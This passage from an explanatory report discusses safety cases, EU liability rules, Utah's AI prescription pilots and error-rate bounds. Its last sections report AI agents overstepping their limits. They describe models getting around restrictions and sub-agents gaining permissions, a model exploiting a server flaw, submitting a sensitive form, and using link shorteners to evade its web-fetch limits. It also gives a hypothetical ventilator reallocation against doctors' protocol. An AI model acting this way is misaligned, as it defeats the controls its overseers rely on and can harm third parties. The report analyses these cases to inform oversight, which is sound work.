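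Parts of a safety case become weaker when nobody can fully specify a component's behaviour. Engineers usually list hazards by asking how each function could go wrong, but an agent with a web browser can do so many things that the list will probably be incomplete. They also have no complete specification to check the agent against, so they have to rely on testing a sample of tasks. Old evidence is harder to reuse because a small change to a prompt can affect behaviour unexpectedly. The argument about limits enforced by software is not weakened, provided the software controls every route to the harm.

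A safety case can also become a formality. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire in flight, and all 14 people on board died. An official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's safety case, completed about a year earlier, had missed the dangers that led to the fire. The people who prepared it had largely assumed the aircraft was safe because of its long record of service. An insurer that writes its safety case after choosing a launch date could easily make the same mistake, so it should have someone with no stake in the launch look for gaps.

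### Legal duties along the supply chain

The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed rules on how the supplier of a component and the firm that assembles the system share responsibility. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems in listed areas. These include setting prices for life and health insurance but not paying claims for spoiled food, so the insurer's four-agent system would probably fall outside them. If the insurer used similar agents to price life insurance, the following provisions would matter most:

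- *Accuracy (Article 15).* The system must be appropriately accurate and robust, and perform consistently throughout its life. The provider, usually the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, must state its accuracy in the instructions. The Act sets no minimum figure.
- *Suppliers (Article 25).* The provider and the supplier of a component must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose AI model.
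- *Change of role (also Article 25).* A company becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes another system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk.

An insurer that buys a general document-reading agent and uses it to price life insurance could therefore take on all of a provider's duties. The original supplier still has to cooperate, unless it clearly stated that nobody should turn its agent into a high-risk system.

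A modification is "substantial" if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it affects compliance with the Act's requirements. A change of intended purpose also counts. This is more lenient than the rule for certificates, which become void whenever the model changes. A provider that planned for a new model from the start, and set out how it would test that model, might be able to install it without a new legal assessment, but would still need new measurements before repeating an old reliability figure.

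Under the Act's 2024 text, most high-risk duties were to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as insurance pricing, so developers should check which date now applies.

A separate EU directive on product liability treats software as a product and covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. If a defective component injures someone or damages their property, that person can claim compensation from the maker of the component as well as the maker of the whole product, without proving negligence. The companies cannot exclude this liability by contract. The directive does not cover purely financial losses, so an underpaid insurance claim would still fall under contract and insurance law.

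Courts may also reject attempts to blame the agent. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which Pan and colleagues cite as an example of an AI failure, the airline's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares. A Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible in 2024 and treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website.

American federal guidance on testing is voluntary. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a general framework for managing AI risks, and in 2026 it published a draft method called TEVV-Athlon. As Pan and colleagues describe it, an organisation sets its objectives, builds tests for its setting, takes measurements, and then questions the evidence. The insurer could follow all four steps and still find its system unreliable.

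Some researchers doubt that responsibility for these systems can always be divided fairly. Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, prove that in certain groups of people and AI agents, no division of responsibility can meet four conditions:

- Only those who helped to cause an outcome are responsible for it.
- Nobody is responsible beyond what they could foresee.
- At least one member has more than a trivial share.
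- The shares add up to the whole.

The result applies when agents often act without human approval, on information their supervisors lack, and when people and agents influence each other in a loop. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that more auditing cannot solve the problem while the agents remain this autonomous. In one of their examples, a hospital system reallocates ventilators against the doctors' protocol, and a patient dies as a result. The doctors did not make the decision, and the developer could not have foreseen it.

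The theorem depends on the second condition, which the law often does not require. The maker of a defective product may have to pay for harm it could not have foreseen, and courts can hold each of several companies liable for the full amount. Tibebu and Shemtaga mention this kind of shared liability as a precedent. Their proof therefore does not rule out an insurer promising compensation, even when nobody can fairly say whose fault an error was.

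### Acne prescriptions in Utah

A pilot in Utah combines several kinds of promise. On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began offering AI-chosen prescriptions for mild to moderate acne. According to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, patients upload photographs of their face and answer questions about their health, and the system recommends a treatment. It may prescribe only treatments applied to the skin. A human clinician handles anything else, and Sunil (2026) reports in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* that severe or complex cases also go to a doctor.

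This restriction limits the harm a wrong prescription can do, whatever the error rate. The limit is stronger if ordinary software enforces the list of permitted treatments than if the AI system is only instructed to follow it.

*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of review by doctors. The last column uses the 3/n rule to show what the doctors could conclude after each stage if they found no errors.

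| Stage | What doctors do | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Approve each prescription before it goes out | 3% |
| Up to the 500th patient | Review each prescription afterwards | 0.6% |
| Later patients | Review a weekly sample | Depends on the size of the sample |

KSL puts the second stage at about 500 more patients, which would bring the total to 600 and lower the bound to 0.5%. At an error rate of 0.6%, 60 of the next 10,000 patients would receive a wrong prescription. That rate may be acceptable for a mild skin cream but not for a drug that can damage the liver.

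The bounds also depend on what counts as an error. Two good doctors may choose different creams for the same patient, so when a doctor disagrees with the AI system, the system isn't always wrong. But a busy doctor who sees the system's recommendation first may approve a poor one. An evaluator could have some doctors choose a treatment before seeing the system's recommendation.

A system with a low average error rate can also fail often on the cases that matter most. Suppose 1 patient in 200 has a more serious condition that looks like acne and needs a doctor. A test on 500 patients would include two or three such people on average, with an 8% chance of including none. Even if the test included three and the system correctly referred them all, the 95% upper bound on the share it misses would be 63%. To test how well the system catches serious cases, the company would need a separate set of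 photographs that includes many of them.

Nolla's chief medical advisor told KSL that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand. If those cases were random and the tests found no errors, the upper bound on the error rate would be 0.03%, far lower than the live stages can show. But the number of cases doesn't show how many errors occurred, and photographs from the company's own tests may be clearer than those patients take at home. The company can therefore still learn something new from the first 100 patients, although they are few.

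Staging protects patients only if bad results can stop the pilot from advancing. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Regulatory Relief for AI-in-Healthcare Products* asks applicants to propose benchmarks for moving to the next stage and a procedure for returning to the previous stage if results worsen. Without a benchmark, a pilot scheduled to advance after its hundredth patient would do so whatever the results. But a strict benchmark, such as no errors in the first 100 patients, can hold back a good system, since one with a 1% error rate would usually make at least one error in that many patients.

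The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) makes the company Nolla fully responsible for monitoring its system. Nolla's terms of service cannot exclude or limit its liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the system's outputs. The agreement relaxes certain rules for 12 months but does not endorse the product, so Nolla cannot present the state's permission as evidence that its system is reliable.

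An earlier pilot in Utah shows how easily people can misread early results. Since January 2026, Doctronic's AI system has processed renewals of existing prescriptions. According to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, the pilot covers 192 drugs, and doctors review the first 250 patients' renewals in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. If they found no errors, the upper bound on the error rate would be 1.2% after 250 patients and 0.24% after 1,250.

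About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* stated that the office had received no reports of serious safety incidents. Doctronic's own analyses rated the reported disagreements between the system and its supervising clinicians as minor-to-moderate risk at most. The state's medical licensing board objected to the pilot, but the law firm Hooper Lundy reports that the office declined to suspend the pilot and found the platform was operating safely.

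At that stage, a licensed practitioner still had to authorise every renewal. The safety record therefore reflected the AI system and the practitioners together, and could not show how safe the system would be alone. The disagreements are better evidence of that, because some might have become wrong renewals if nobody had checked. To calculate an error rate from them, the office would also need the total number of requests and a judgement on who was right in each case. The office said it needed more time before drawing firm conclusions.

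### What AI developers disclose

An insurer that builds its system on another company's model depends partly on what that company discloses. Developers usually publish a system card with each major model, describing its tests and their results. One of Anthropic's cards includes a figure on sub-agents. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, by hugobowne, reports that Anthropic monitored Claude Mythos Preview, a model it has since replaced, and found that it got around a restriction in fewer than 0.01% of completions. The rate for sub-agents gaining extra permissions was also below 0.01%.

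A completion is a single response from the model, and a long task can require thousands. If 0.01% of completions broke a restriction and the violations were independent, about 10% of tasks with 1,000 completions would contain at least one. The true share could be much lower, since 0.01% is an upper limit and violations may cluster in a few tasks. It could also be higher if the monitoring missed some violations. A developer of a composed system needs the rate per task, which the published figure doesn't give.

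The conditions matter just as much. When researchers supplied the beginning of the model's output in a coding test, the same model behaved destructively 18% to 25% of the time, compared with 40% to 48% for Claude Opus 4.6. This test measured how the model behaves once something has started to go wrong, while the monitoring figures cover ordinary use. An insurer shouldn't use either set of figures as the failure rate of its own system.

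Pan and colleagues describe experiments in which some teams of agents with a central coordinator broke authorisation rules more often as tasks passed through more levels of delegation, even when they completed more of the work. They recommend checking every important action against the original authorisation, because a summary that has passed through several agents may leave out a restriction. If a manager approves one payment of $300 on a claim, the payment program should look up that approval instead of accepting an agent's statement that the manager approved the claim.

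Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) gives examples from real websites, some run by US government agencies. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form when it should not have, and reached data that required a token or a fee. It also used link-shortening services to get around limits in its web-fetching tool. Anthropic describes the real-world impact of these cases as minimal.

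The link-shortening cases show that an enforced limit can fail even when the code that applies it has no errors. A tool that inspects only the address an agent types may not recognise a forbidden page behind a short link, so a developer who promises that an agent will never open certain pages has to check where each link finally leads. After the incidents, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This much broader limit is easier to enforce but rules out some realistic tests.
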